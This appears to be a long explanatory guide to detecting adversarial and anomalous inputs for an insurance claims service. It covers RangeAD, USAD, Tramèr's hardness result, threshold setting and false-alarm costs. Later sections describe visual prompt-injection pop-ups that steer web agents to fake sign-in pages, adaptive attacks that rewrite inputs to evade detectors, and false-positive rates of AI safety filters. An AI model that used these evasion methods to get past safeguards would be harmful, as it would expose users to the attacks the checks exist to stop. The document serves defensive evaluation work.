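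They tested the method on 12 tabular datasets against 18 other anomaly detectors. The main models were small classifiers with layers of 100, 500 or 1,000 neurons. Even the weakest of the three versions had an average AUC of 0.79, slightly better than the 0.76 of the best competitor, an autoencoder. At an AUC of 0.79, a normal input still scores higher than an anomalous one about a fifth of the time. The researchers also left out datasets on which the main model was less than 70% accurate. That is reasonable for a method meant for deployed models, but it may favour the method.

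In the image test, the main model was a Swin-v2 classifier trained on ImageNet, and the ranges came from 100,000 ordinary photographs. The researchers tried four versions, combining two points for reading the activations with two values of σ.

| Unusual inputs | RangeAD, AUC | Isolation forest | Autoencoder | DeepSVDD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optical illusions of animals | 0.989–0.995 | 0.999 | 0.947 | 0.883 |
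| Astronomy pictures | 0.909–0.963 | 0.498 | 0.186 | 0.676 |
| Gunshots among city sounds | 0.880–0.914 | 0.694 | 0.800 | 0.793 |

The autoencoder's 0.186 on astronomy pictures is far worse than guessing. It gave them lower anomaly scores than ordinary photographs, probably because a mostly black picture is easy to reconstruct. The image comparison isn't quite even, because memory limits meant the autoencoder and DeepSVDD had only a tenth of the preparation data.

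RangeAD adds very little overhead. In the image test, checking the ranges took about 0.014 seconds, compared with 0.8 seconds for the isolation forest and two to four minutes for the other two methods. On tabular data it took about 2 milliseconds, compared with 3.7 milliseconds for the fastest competitor. These times exclude running the main model, which the service would do anyway. Storing two limits for each of the 17,664 neurons in the larger version takes about 140 kilobytes.

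Hinkamp and colleagues argue that a trained model already holds useful knowledge about what is normal, but their results support this only in part. On the tabular datasets, untrained networks beat almost every competitor, so much of the benefit may come from checking hundreds of random combinations of the inputs instead of each input alone. Training did improve the results further.

The test inputs were galaxies, gunshots, animals drawn as illusions and unfamiliar classes of record. None was adversarial, so although RangeAD can help the claims service find the car in the tree with little compute, there is no evidence yet that it would find the altered bumper.

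### Before the main model or inside it

A separate detector runs before the main model and can stop an input from reaching it. A detector that uses the main model's activations cannot run until the model has processed the input, so it can only withhold the result.

How much this matters depends on what the main model does. The damage classifier only returns a grade, so withholding the grade is nearly as good as never calculating it. The service must hold back the language model's whole summary until the detector has finished. If a model can send messages or make payments while it works, withholding its final answer may be too late. Neither kind of detector replaces the earlier size limits, but only a separate detector can stop an input designed to exhaust the main model's processor time before it reaches that model.

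Some detectors can score an input partway through the model's run. A language model processes the whole prompt before generating its first word, so the entropy detector can flag the prompt before any output exists. An autoencoder at the first layer of an image model needs only that layer's activations, so the service could in principle stop the run early.

Reading activations also requires access to the model. An insurer that rents a language model through an online service usually receives only the model's text output, so it can't use SAEgis or RangeAD. When a company replaces or retrains its model, it has to record the neurons' ranges again or train new autoencoders. A separate detector can stay in use, but the pictures it classifies as normal may not match the inputs that the main model handles well. It also takes more compute, since it repeats work the main model already does.

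A service can use a score that takes little compute to decide when to run a detector that takes more. Alshaalan and Rodrigues used their entropy score to choose which prompts to send to LLaMA Guard, a language model that classifies texts as safe or unsafe. In a test with mostly harmless traffic, this cut the number of calls to LLaMA Guard by a modest 17–22% without reducing the quality of detection.

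| Method | Best suited to | Data needed | Extra computation | Can it act before the main model? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Range and rarity tests | Form fields | Ordinary claims | Microseconds | Yes |
| Mahalanobis distance | Images | Labelled training pictures, many more than there are features | A matrix calculation | Only with a second model |
| Feature squeezing | Images | Ordinary pictures, to set the threshold | One more run of the classifier per squeezer | Only with a second model |
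| Perplexity | Text | Ordinary descriptions | One run of a small language model | Yes |
| SAEgis | Images sent to a vision-language model | 500,000 training samples, 900 clean pictures and 10 to 100 altered ones | The autoencoders, during the model's own run | No |
| RangeAD | Form data, images and sound | Ordinary inputs | A comparison per neuron | No |

The claims service could begin with range tests on the form, windowed perplexity on the description and RangeAD on the damage classifier. These need no examples of attacks, and only the perplexity model adds substantially to the computing bill. Feature squeezing is the natural next step for photographs. It needs no labelled data or examples of attacks, and of the methods here that meet those conditions and have published results against altered pictures, it needs the least computation. To save computation, the service could run it only on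 photographs that the classifier grades as destroyed, where an inflated grade would cost the insurer most.

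## Testing a detector against an attacker who knows it

Most detection rates for anomaly scores come from attacks that researchers made before running the detector. A high rate on these attacks is weak evidence of security, because an attacker who knows about the detector can choose an input to evade it. If a detector flags 99 of 100 kinds of attack, an attacker who knows which kind it misses can send only that kind, and the detection rate in use falls from 99% to zero.

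In *USAD*, Zhou, Tian and colleagues (2026) found that one statistical test flagged every batch of ten adversarial pictures made without regard to the test, but only 19% of the batches made with knowledge of it. Carlini and Wagner's 2017 review had already found ten detectors to be much weaker than claimed.

The test should assume that the attacker knows how the detector works, because a detector built from a published paper and open-source code is hard to keep secret for years. An insurer should probably still keep the details of its detector private.

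### Turning a detector into a classifier

Tramèr (2022), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proved that anyone with a robust detector could, in principle, turn it into a classifier that withstands alterations half as large. Detection is therefore only slightly easier than robust classification, even though a detector doesn't have to work out what a picture showed before somebody altered it.

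Treat the classifier and its detector as one system, which either returns a label or rejects the picture. The system is robust on a clean photograph x, within distance ε, if it meets two conditions:

- It accepts x itself and labels it correctly.
- For every altered picture within ε of x, it either returns the correct label or rejects the picture.

Now suppose that an attacker shifts x by up to ε/2, which gives the altered picture x̂. Tramèr's new classifier handles it in two steps:

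1. Run the system on x̂. If the system accepts the picture, return its label.
2. If the system rejects x̂, search all the pictures within ε/2 of x̂ for any one that the system accepts. Call that picture x′ and return its label.

A label from step 1 is correct because x̂ is within ε of x, where the system never accepts a picture under a wrong label. For step 2, the proof uses the triangle inequality, which says that going from one point to another by way of a third is never shorter than going directly:

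d(x, x′) ≤ d(x, x̂) + d(x̂, x′) ≤ ε/2 + ε/2 = ε.

So x′ is also within ε of x, and its label must be correct too. The search always finds something, because the clean photograph x is within ε/2 of x̂ and the system accepts it under the first condition. Without that condition, a system that rejected every picture would count as robust, and the search would find nothing.

Suppose ε = 8/255, the earlier limit of 8 on the 0–255 scale, and the attacker raises one value in the clean photograph from 100 to 104. At that position the search covers 100 to 108, a range that includes the original 100 and stays within 8 of it. The same holds at every other position, so a detector that is robust to changes of 8 gives a classifier that is robust to changes of 4.

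Nobody could run this classifier, because it would have to search too many pictures. Each of the 150,528 colour values in a resized photograph can take up to nine whole-number values in the search, so the number of pictures to try has about 143,600 digits. More efficient searches exist, but Tramèr describes the problem as intractable for a neural network.

A similar result holds for error-correcting codes, where a code that can detect a certain number of errors in a message can correct half as many. The converse of Tramèr's result also holds. A classifier that is robust within ε/2 can be turned into a detector that is robust within ε, though this detector is also very slow and may reject some clean pictures that the classifier would have labelled correctly.

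### Checking claims against known classifiers

The proof is useful because researchers have tested robust classifiers far more thoroughly than detectors. If a paper reports that its detector and classifier together are 90% robust within 8/255 on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small pictures, few readers would know whether to believe it. Tramèr's result shows that the claim implies a classifier that is 90% robust within 4/255. In 2022 the best known classifier trained without extra data reached about 79%, so a reader should be as suspicious of the detector as of a classifier reported to beat the record by 11 points.

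The implied classifier is extremely slow, so one could object that a slow enough classifier might easily beat the record. Tramèr replies that nobody knows how to use more computing time to gain robustness, and that the limiting factor seems to be data. Adversarially trained models already classify every CIFAR-10 training picture correctly under attack, but they do much worse on new pictures. The construction needs no extra training data. This is a reasonable argument but not a proof, and Tramèr leaves the question open.

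He applied the check to 14 published detectors. Where a paper gave its error rates separately, he used

robust accuracy ≥ 1 − (false-positive rate + share of attacks missed + classifier's ordinary error rate).

This estimate is cautious, since it can count the same picture twice. Even so, the claims for 12 of the 14 detectors implied classifiers more robust than any then known, most of them by a wide margin. For example, the results for the 2018 Mahalanobis detector implied a CIFAR-10 classifier with at least 81% accuracy within 10/255, when the best known had 59%. Those for feature squeezing implied 67% on ImageNet photographs, when the best known had 54%.

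One test of a detector for altered handwritten digits allowed changes larger than the average distance between an image of a digit and the nearest image of a different digit. A change that large can produce a genuine image of another digit, which no detector could sensibly flag.

Tramèr's main explanation for the inflated claims is that most of the papers tested only stored attacks.

Where researchers have proved a system's robustness mathematically, the figures fit the theorem closely. In the comparison, the best classifier with proven robustness was 39% robust within 4/255, and the best such detector was 37% robust within 8/255. The factor of two therefore seems to describe real systems fairly well, though the evidence is only two pairs of figures.

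### What the hardness result does not show

The theorem doesn't prove that any of the 12 claims is false, since somebody could have made a breakthrough in classification without noticing, though this is unlikely. The comparison also depends on the best classifiers at the time, so anyone who uses the check now needs current figures.

More importantly for an insurer, robustness in the theorem means withstanding the worst picture within the limit. An attacker who can send only a few queries, or who knows nothing about the model, may never find that picture. A detector that fails Tramèr's standard could therefore still stop many of the people who actually attack a claims service. The operator would have to measure how many separately, and record the limits assumed for the attacker, because the theorem gives no estimate.

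The proof also requires a distance that obeys the triangle inequality. Tramèr points out that the usual measure of an adversarial patch, such as a printed sticker, does not. Forged evidence and injected instructions are even less like the small alterations the theorem covers. The theorem concerns a system that judges one input at a time, so it does not directly apply to stateful detection or to a test on a whole batch.

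### A test protocol

A good test of a detector meets five conditions.

The testers state a threat model that specifies what the attacker knows, how large an alteration is allowed, and how they measure its size. They attack the classifier and the detector together, because an attack succeeds only if the input is misclassified and not flagged. They hold the false-positive rate fixed, since any detector can catch more attacks by flagging more legitimate inputs. Finally, someone with no stake in the result repeats the test.

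Two detectors published in 2026 show how far current work meets these conditions.

### USAD

USAD tests a batch of pictures instead of a single picture. It compares the batch with a reference set of clean pictures, using the features that the classifier computes just before its final layer, and combines two measurements.

The first is how widely the features spread. For a set of pictures, let

V = 1 − the average similarity between two different pictures in the set,

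where similarity runs from 0 to 1. The statistic is the squared difference between V for the clean pictures and V for the batch. If the clean pictures have an average similarity of 0.7 and the new ones 0.5, the two values of V are 0.3 and 0.5, and the statistic is 0.04. The second measurement concerns stability. The program adds slight random noise to each picture 200 times, records how the features vary, and compares the results for the two sets.

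To set the threshold, the program mixes the clean and new pictures, splits them at random 100 times and recalculates the combined statistic for each split. If the new pictures are clean and of the same kind as the reference set, the statistic for the original split should be similar to those for the random splits. The program flags the batch when the original statistic is higher than about 95% of the random ones. Zhou and colleagues prove that this limits false alarms to 5% of clean batches, which is a firmer guarantee than most detectors offer.

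In the main adaptive test, the attacker had full access to the classifier and the detector and could change each colour value by up to 4/255. USAD flagged 82% of batches of 10 pictures and at least 99.8% of batches of 20 or more. The spread measurement that had fallen from 100% to 19% caught only 61% of batches of 50 when used alone, so the second measurement accounted for much of the detection.

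These figures are probably too favourable, because the attacks in the paper's main experiments ran for only five optimisation steps. In an appendix, the researchers ran a different adaptive attack with 200 steps, and USAD flagged 44.8% of batches of 50. The two attacks differ in more than length, so the extra steps may not explain the whole drop. USAD still did better than a recent detector that judges pictures one at a time, which caught none of the attacks in the same test.

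Every picture in those batches was adversarial. In another experiment, Zhou and colleagues mixed adversarial pictures with clean ones, this time using a limit of 8/255 and an attack that wasn't designed to evade the detector.

| Share of batch that is adversarial | Batches of 50 flagged | Batches of 200 flagged | Batches of 1,000 flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 65% | 89% | 96% |
| 5% | 15% | 32% | 40% |
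| 2% | 5% | 9% | 11% |
| 1% | No attack in the batch | 6% | 7% |

When attacks made up only 1% or 2% of a batch, USAD's detection rate was only slightly above its false-alarm rate. According to the paper's analysis, this is because halving the share of attacks roughly quadruples the data the test needs, and bigger batches help less and less when the reference set stays the same size. With n clean pictures and m new ones, the effective sample size is nm / (n + m). With 100 clean pictures, it rises only from 33 to 91 as the batch grows from 50 to 1,000, and it can never exceed 100.

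In the claims service, 0.01% of requests are attacks. If the insurer divided a day's photographs into 1,000 batches of 1,000, USAD would flag about 50 batches, or 50,000 photographs, containing perhaps five attacks. Picking batches at random would do about as well. USAD makes more sense for a batch from a single source, such as one repair garage's uploads, where attacks could make up a large share, but it cannot help against a customer who sends one altered photograph.

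The 5% guarantee also assumes that ordinary traffic still resembles the reference set. On a newer collection of clean pictures in the same ten categories, one measurement flagged 7.8% of batches and the other 9.8%. Photographs taken after a hailstorm could well have a similar effect.

### Signature-guided training

Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026), in *Learning to Verify*, present a detector that judges each picture by itself. They leave the existing classifier unchanged and train a second network, the verifier, to check its answers. When the classifier chooses a class, the anomaly score is

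1 − the probability that the verifier gives to the same class.

If the classifier grades a bumper as destroyed and the verifier gives "destroyed" a probability of 0.10, the score is 0.90. Each class has its own threshold, set so that about 5% of clean pictures in that class exceed it.

The verifier starts as a copy of the classifier. It is trained on clean pictures and adversarial ones made to mislead both networks, and it learns to give the altered pictures their original labels. The "signatures" in the paper's title are patterns of up to 256 internal activations that distinguish genuine pictures of a class from adversarial ones aimed at that class, not records of known attacks. The researchers use them to make the training examples harder, and the finished detector works without them.

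They tested the verifier on three sets of pictures, against attackers who knew both networks. Each test used 1,000 altered pictures that had made the classifier choose a particular wrong class. Three of the four attacks could change each colour value by at most 8/255, and the verifier had trained on only one of them. The fourth limited the total change, measured as the square root of the sum of the squared changes.

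| Pictures | Flagged, limit on each value (three attacks) | Flagged, limit on total change |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (objects and animals) | 39% | 2.7% |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 42–43% | 2.4% |
| STL-10 (objects and animals) | 47% | 62% |

All of these detection rates are for a false-positive rate of 5%. The three attacks in the middle column had similar detection rates, which is encouraging because two of them were new to the verifier. But the verifier trained only on alterations with a limit on each value, and on two of the three datasets it failed almost completely when the limit changed. There it flagged less than 3% of attacks, a smaller share than of clean pictures. The AUCs for those two results were 0.65 and 0.72, which look mediocre but respectable, so a buyer who saw only the AUC would not suspect such low detection rates.

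The verifier still did much better than four older methods, each of which faced an attack aimed at its own score. None of the four flagged more than 2.4% of the attacks. One of them, a simplified form of the Mahalanobis detector, flagged between 0% and 1.4%.

Tramèr's check gives no reason to doubt the CIFAR-10 result. A 5% false positive rate, 61% of attacks missed and a 7% error rate on ordinary inputs imply a robust accuracy of at least 27% within 4/255, far below the 79% that classifiers had reached by 2022. This claim is more modest than most of the 14, which makes it easier to believe.

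The paper's title overstates the role of the signatures. Vashagh and Razavi-Far report that when they trained a verifier without them, the share of CIFAR-10 attacks that got through fell from 57% to 51%. The signatures mainly improved the verifier's accuracy on clean pictures. Without training on adversarial examples, 99.8% of attacks got through.

The paper's figures for house numbers in the comparison without signatures also have a small problem. They are described as averages over three runs of 1,000 pictures each, but one average is 56.35%, which would be 1,690.5 pictures out of 3,000. Those rows probably come from two runs.

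| Condition | USAD | Signature-guided verifier |
|---|---|---|
| Threat model | Stated: mainly 1/255 to 8/255 per colour value | Stated: 8/255 per colour value, plus a limit on total change |
| Attacker's knowledge | Classifier and detector | Classifier and verifier |
| Joint attack | Yes, but short in the main test; a longer one cut detection to 45% | Yes, with at least 80 steps; 96% or more of attempts fooled the classifier |
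| False-positive rate | 5% of clean batches | About 5% of clean pictures |
| Independent replication | None reported | None reported |

Both papers meet the first four conditions better than most of the detector papers Tramèr reviewed, and the code for both is public, so others can repeat the work. Neither paper tested photographs of damaged cars or an attacker limited to a handful of queries. An insurer could not predict from these results how either detector would perform on its own traffic.

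### Judging a claim

A buyer who reads "detects 99% of adversarial attacks" in a brochure or an abstract can work through these points with the vendor or the paper:

1. Ask which alterations the figure covers, how large they may be and how the testers measured them. Ask for a second distance measure too, since a detector can do well under one and fail under another.
2. Find out what the attacker in the test knew. "We used the standard attacks" usually means a stored set.
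3. Check that the attack aimed at the model and the detector together, and look for the share of attempts that fooled the model. If that share is low, the detector may owe its score to a feeble attack.
4. See whether the testers made the attack stronger until the detection rate stopped falling. If it was still falling when they stopped, the published figure is too high.
5. Insist on a detection rate at a stated false-positive rate. An AUC or an overall accuracy is no substitute.
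6. Compare the test data with the traffic that the service receives. A result for batches full of attacks does not carry over to a service where one request in 10,000 is an attack.
7. For small alterations to single images, halve ε and look up the best robust classifier at that distance. If the claim implies a better one, ask why the developers didn't announce it.
8. Look for a version of the system with the advertised feature removed. The feature in the name may contribute little.
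9. Ask who else has repeated the test. A vendor with no independent result can let the buyer hire testers, give them full access to the detector and see the report before signing.

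## Setting thresholds and counting the cost of false alarms

Suppose the insurer buys a detector that flags 95% of attacks and 2% of harmless requests, and independent testers have confirmed both figures. An ordinary day at the claims service looks like this:

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Harmless requests | 19,998 | 979,902 | 999,900 |
| All requests | 20,093 | 979,907 | 1,000,000 |

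Only 95 of the 20,093 flagged requests are attacks, a precision of 0.47%. Reviewing every flagged request at two minutes each takes claims handlers about 670 hours a day, a full day's work for 84 people.

The same detector looks excellent on a test set that is half attacks. Given 1,000 attacks and 1,000 harmless requests, it flags 950 of the first and 20 of the second, for a precision of 98%. The base rate accounts for the whole difference. If π is the base rate, d the detection rate and f the false-positive rate, then

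precision = πd / (πd + (1 − π)f).

When π is tiny, precision depends far more on the false-positive rate f than on the detection rate d. Raising the detection rate from 95% to 100% lifts precision only from 0.47% to 0.50%. Cutting the false-positive rate to 0.1% lifts it to 8.7% and reduces review time to about 36 hours a day, assuming the detector still catches 95% of attacks, though a stricter threshold usually misses more. For half of the flags to be correct, the false-positive rate has to fall to about 0.01%.

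A request flagged by the original detector is still 47 times as likely to be an attack as an average request. That justifies a quick second look but is far from enough to refuse someone's claim.

*The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) made this argument about network intrusion detection software. Axelsson imagined a small network that writes 1,000,000 log records a day and suffers two intrusions, each leaving traces in ten records. Even a detector that catches every intrusion needs a false-alarm rate of about 1 in 100,000 to reach a precision of 66%. If it catches only 70% of them at that rate, precision falls only to 58%. If the false-alarm rate rises to 1 in 1,000, precision is about 2% even when the detector catches every intrusion, and Axelsson expected that nobody would care about the alarms any more.

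He had no experiments on security staff to support that last point, so he relied on research into people who run power stations, paper mills and ships. That research suggested that most operators stop trusting an alarm by the time half of its warnings are false. At the claims service, more than 99% of the warnings would be false.

### Setting a threshold from clean data

The company can choose a detector's threshold without any examples of attacks:

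1. Collect N recent requests. Have people read the few hundred with the highest scores and remove any attacks.
2. Sort the rest by score.
3. For a target false-positive rate f, count down to position k = f × (N + 1) and use that score as the threshold.
4. Run the detector on a second set of harmless requests and count the alarms.

With 99,999 clean requests and a target false-alarm rate of 0.1%, k is 100, so the hundredth-highest score becomes the threshold. The true rate at that threshold varies with the sample. Its typical relative error is about 1/√k, or 10% here, so it probably lies between 0.08% and 0.12%. With k = 2, as in the sparse-autoencoder detector's 2% target on 100 pictures, the typical error is about 70%.

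Reading the sample in the first step matters because attacks left in it can distort a threshold, just as they can distort an inferred schema. A random sample of 30,000 requests contains about three attacks, and a threshold set just above their scores would let similar attacks through.

The fourth step gives an upper limit on the false-positive rate. If the true rate is f, the chance of seeing no alarms in n independent harmless inputs is (1 − f)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5% and solving gives

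f ≈ 3/n.

If the detector raises no alarms in 30,000 inputs, we can therefore say with 95% confidence that its false-alarm rate is below about 0.01%. A rate of 0.01% would still produce 100 false alarms a day, as many as there are attacks. If the detector raises three alarms in the 30,000, the best estimate is 0.01%, but the upper limit rises to about 0.026%.

The limit assumes that the photographs are independent, which is a strong condition. Suppose the 30,000 photographs come from 3,000 customers who sent ten each, and photographs from the same customer tend to get similar scores, with a correlation of 0.5. The sample is then equivalent to only about 30,000 / (1 + 9 × 0.5), or 5,450, independent photographs, and the limit is closer to 0.055%. Taking one photograph from each of 30,000 customers avoids this problem.

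Measuring how a threshold affects detection requires attack data as well as clean data. In *Passing the Test You Trained On*, Liu (2026) tested fifteen prompt-injection detectors on text that software tools return to an AI agent, such as calendar entries and payment confirmations. Some of this text came from AgentDojo, a set of test tasks for agents. One detector, PIGuard, flagged 29.5% of harmless AgentDojo outputs at its default threshold. When Liu raised the threshold until PIGuard flagged only 1% of them, it caught 2.1% of the attacks. Another detector, Horizon-Labs, caught 82.2% at the same false-positive rate. Liu acknowledges that these results make all the detectors look slightly better than they are, because he set each threshold on the same harmless outputs he used to measure it.

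Sometimes no threshold keeps false alarms acceptably low without missing too many attacks. *PIDS-Bench* (2026) tested detectors on difficult harmless text, including ordinary discussion of security. Even at the threshold that produced the fewest false alarms while keeping a high combined score for precision and detection, every type of detector had a false-positive rate well above 10% on difficult text from outside sources. The best detector rated many of these texts as near-certain attacks, so a threshold high enough to accept them would also have let real attacks through. Training on more harmless examples nearly eliminated the errors on text that the researchers had written themselves, but left most of the errors on outside text. The researchers hypothesize that these errors occur because detectors learn the vocabulary that tends to accompany attacks.

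### Drift and rare groups

The 0.01% limit holds only while new requests resemble the sample. Suppose a phone maker updates its camera software and a tenth of the insurer's customers install the update. If the detector flags 5% of their new pictures, it produces 5,000 false alarms a day. The low base rate makes this kind of drift easy to notice. Nearly every flag is a false alarm, so the share of requests flagged closely approximates the false-positive rate, without any labeling.

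A detector's false-alarm rate can vary widely between kinds of text. In Liu's results, ProtectAI v2, a widely available detector, flagged 0.5% of web pages and 1.2% of business emails. On two sets of agent tasks, it flagged 30.1% of the harmless outputs from AgentDojo and 66.9% of those from τ-bench, whose tools return data in a different format. A company that calibrated the detector on web pages would have expected one false alarm in 200 harmless outputs, but would have received about one in three on AgentDojo and two in three on τ-bench.

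An average false-positive rate can also hide a much higher rate for one group. Suppose 5% of the insurer's customers write in a second language, and a text detector flags 20% of their honest descriptions but only about 1.05% of everyone else's. The overall false-positive rate is 2%, the same as in the first example, but half of the false alarms fall on that 5% of customers.

*Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes filters that Anthropic, an AI company, built to stop its models from helping people make weapons. The filters wrongly flagged 1.50% of one set of chemistry questions and 26.05% of a harder set. Larger classifiers generally raised fewer false alarms at the same level of protection, which suggests that the smaller ones had trouble following difficult chemistry. Such a filter would often interrupt professional chemists, even though students might hardly notice it.

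*Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics* (2026) attributes false alarms to defenses that react to where text appears, to particular trigger words, or to whole topics. The researchers also found that a high rate of rejected attacks can conceal serious failures on harmless inputs.

The insurer should therefore report false-positive rates by group, using facts it already has: damage type, phone model, language, upload route, and whether the picture was taken in daylight. Each group needs a large enough sample. A random sample of 30,000 requests includes about 1,500 from a group that makes up 5% of customers. If none of those 1,500 raises a false alarm, the group's false-positive rate could still be as high as 0.2%. A group that makes up 0.1% of customers has only about 30 requests in the sample, so its rate could be as high as about 10% even with no false alarms. The insurer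 can fix this by sampling rare groups more heavily.

The service could also set a separate threshold for each group. This evens out the false alarm rates, but an attacker can often choose which group to appear in. For example, if descriptions in Portuguese get a more lenient threshold, attackers can write in Portuguese.

### Combining several checks

False alarms add up across the layers of a pipeline. If five independent checks each flag 1% of honest requests, and any one check can reject a request, together they wrongly reject 1 − 0.99⁵, or about 4.9%, of honest requests. To keep the total at or below 1%, the company can allow each check a false-alarm rate of 0.2%. This works even if the checks aren't independent, because the total cannot exceed the sum of the individual rates.

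Requiring two checks to agree has the opposite effect. Suppose the service sends the 20,093 flagged requests to a second check with a 90% detection rate and a 1% false-positive rate:

| | Attacks flagged | Harmless requests flagged | Precision | Review time a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First check alone | 95 | 19,998 | 0.47% | 670 hours |
| Both checks | 85.5 | 200 | 30% | 9.5 hours |

The second check removes 99% of the false alarms but lowers the detection rate from 95% to 85.5%. The service misses nearly ten more attacks a day, but one or two people can now review the alarms.

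This calculation assumes that the two checks make unrelated mistakes, which is seldom true. If both tend to flag photographs taken at night by mistake, the second check will flag far more than 1% of the harmless requests that the first has already flagged. If it flags 20% of them, about 4,000 false alarms remain and precision is 2.1% instead of 30%. In the worst case, the first check has already flagged every harmless request that the second one flags, which leaves about 10,000 false alarms and a precision below 1%.

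Correlation affects the detection rate much less, since that rate must lie between 85% and 90% however the two checks overlap. The second check's false-positive rate on ordinary traffic can be badly misleading, so the number to measure is its rate on harmless requests that the first check flagged.

When any single check can reject an input, correlated checks wrongly reject fewer honest customers than independent ones. If five checks each wrongly reject 1% of honest customers, they reject 1% in total when they all flag the same people, and 4.9% when they are independent. But correlated checks are also likely to miss the same attacks, so all five may catch few more than one check would.

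The false-positive rate per output is not enough to predict how many customers a service will turn away, because false alarms can cluster within the same tasks. An agent reads several tool outputs during one task, and a single false alarm can stop the whole task. Liu's AgentDojo test had 339 harmless outputs from 97 tasks. ProtectAI v2 flagged 30.1% of the outputs and would have stopped 69.1% of the tasks. Meta's Prompt Guard 1 flagged slightly more outputs, 31.9%, but would have stopped only 53.6% of the tasks, because its false alarms were more clustered.

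Checks tend to work better together when they examine different things. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) paired a probe, a very small classifier that reads the main model's internal activations, with a separate language model trained to recognise harmful conversations. The two classifiers' scores were less closely correlated than those of two separate language models, and the pair let fewer stored attacks through than two language models did at a matched refusal rate.

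The final system runs the probe on all traffic and sends about 5.5% of it to the second classifier. For those requests, it bases its decision on a weighted average of the two scores, 55% probe and 45% classifier. The advantage over two yes-or-no votes is that a request that barely triggers the probe needs a higher classifier score to be flagged than one that triggers it strongly.

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes a similar arrangement with two thresholds on the probe's score. The probe decides the clear cases, and a more expensive language model decides those between the thresholds. Moving the thresholds apart sends more cases to the expensive model. The researchers also track false positives separately for random long inputs and for short inputs that tend to set off the probe.

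### Retraining a detector on the attacks

When a detector misses an attack, the natural response is to train it on that attack. In *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection*, Zhang, Zhong and colleagues (2026) measured how this training can affect false alarms.

The researchers tested AI agents that use websites on a person's behalf. Computer-use agents receive only screenshots, while browser-use agents also receive a list of the page's buttons and links. The researchers put pop-ups on copies of ten real websites, with ordinary messages such as "Your session has expired". The button in the pop-up led to the attacker's sign-in or permission page, or downloaded a file, and nothing in the screenshot revealed the destination. They counted an agent as compromised if it typed into the fake sign-in form, granted the permission or requested the file before the defence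 raised an alarm.

The detector WARD-2B had stopped every compromise in an older test with openly malicious pop-ups, but it was almost useless here. The researchers then retrained it on their own attack pages.

| | Computer-use agent: before | Computer-use agent: after | Browser-use agent: before | Browser-use agent: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent compromised | 91.5% | 0% | 87.0% | 0% |
| False alarms, harmless versions of the same pop-ups | 1.1% | 38.9% | 1.1% | 76.7% |
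| False alarms, harmless pop-ups from the older test | 0% | 45.6% | 0% | 42.1% |

The retrained detector had probably learned that pop-ups are suspicious, which is true of the training pages but not of the web. At the claims service, a detector with the first agent's figures would flag about 389,000 legitimate requests a day and have a precision of 0.03%.

The 0% is also weaker evidence than it looks, because Zhang and colleagues do not describe testing the retrained detector on attack pages kept out of its training, or running a new adaptive attack against it. They already had an adaptive attack that used a language model to rewrite a pop-up for up to ten rounds, with feedback from the defence. Against SnapGuard, the detector that had done best on the original pages, this attack raised the compromise rate from 15.9% to 80.6% for the browser-use agent and from 24.3% to 78.3% for the computer-use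 agent.

Before the retraining, the researchers had also measured false alarms on harmless pages, using one clean page and one page with a cookie banner from each of the ten websites. They ran each page three times, for 60 runs per agent, and none of the detectors raised an alarm. By the formula above, no alarms in 60 independent inputs is consistent with a true rate as high as nearly 5%. But three runs of the same page are nearly the same input, so it is safer to count only the 20 different pages, which limit the rate to about 14%. At the claims service, those rates would produce about 50,000 and 140,000 false alarms a day. None of the test pages had the kind of pop-up that later set off the retrained detector.

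Sixty runs are plenty for discovering a high rate. DeAction, a guard that checks whether each action fits the user's task, raised false alarms in 43 of the 60 runs with the browser-use agent and in 5 of 60 with the other. In return, it lowered the browser-use agent's compromise rate on the original attack pages from 89.3% to 70.4%. (The researchers had replaced the language model inside DeAction, so the original might do better.)

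### Rates that developers report

Some AI companies publish figures for the filters on their own products. These figures give an idea of what a large company can achieve and tolerate, but they do not predict the error rate of a claims filter, because the companies' filters mainly look for requests for help with weapons or hacking, and some also read the model's answers.

The lowest figure comes from Cunningham and colleagues at Anthropic. They ran their two-stage system on real traffic for a month from 1 December 2025 without letting it act, and it would have refused 0.05% of queries. That figure includes correct refusals, so the share of traffic wrongly refused must be lower. At the claims service, 0.05% would be 500 requests a day.

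The paper contrasts this with the 0.38% reported for the system in *Constitutional Classifiers*. That comparison probably overstates the new design's improvement. In the paper's table, a rebuilt version of the older design refused 0.073% of production traffic, and a simpler two-stage system without the probe refused 0.036%, less than the final system. The final system's clearer advantages were lower compute use and fewer serious vulnerabilities found per attempt.

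Later figures are higher or less precise. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it said that its safeguards triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average and would sometimes catch harmless requests. This figure is not directly comparable with the 0.05%, because a session can contain many queries. The average also hides wide variation. A chart in *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems*, a newsletter report on independent tests of the model, shows that it handed over to a weaker model 100% of the time on one benchmark, ProgramBench.

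Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a "safety margin", a threshold deliberately set low enough to block some requests that are probably harmless, so that fewer dangerous ones get through. After Amazon researchers found a way around the filter, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocked the technique in over 99% of cases. The company says the new classifier also flags more harmless coding requests but doesn't say how many more, so outsiders cannot judge the trade-off.

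The margin was wider still for biology. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), the company launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked, then rewrote the filter's rules and retrained it. This cut biology-related blocking by about 85% in Anthropic's own tests. Without the starting rate, that could be a drop from 2% to 0.3% or from 20% to 3%. The Fable 5.1 system card (September 2026) reports fewer false positives than Fable 5 had at launch, but more frequent triggering than with Opus 5, another Anthropic model.

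OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* warns that automated checks can mistake legitimate security work for misuse. OpenAI expects its measures to affect "a very small portion of traffic", but that portion can include much of a security researcher's daily work.

### Choosing a response by expected cost

The harm from a false alarm depends on what the service does next. Rejecting the request outright denies an honest customer the service. Reviewing it takes staff time and causes delay if there are too few staff. Twenty reviewers working eight hours each can handle 4,800 of the insurer's 20,093 flagged requests a day, so the queue grows by about 15,300 a day until somebody changes the threshold.

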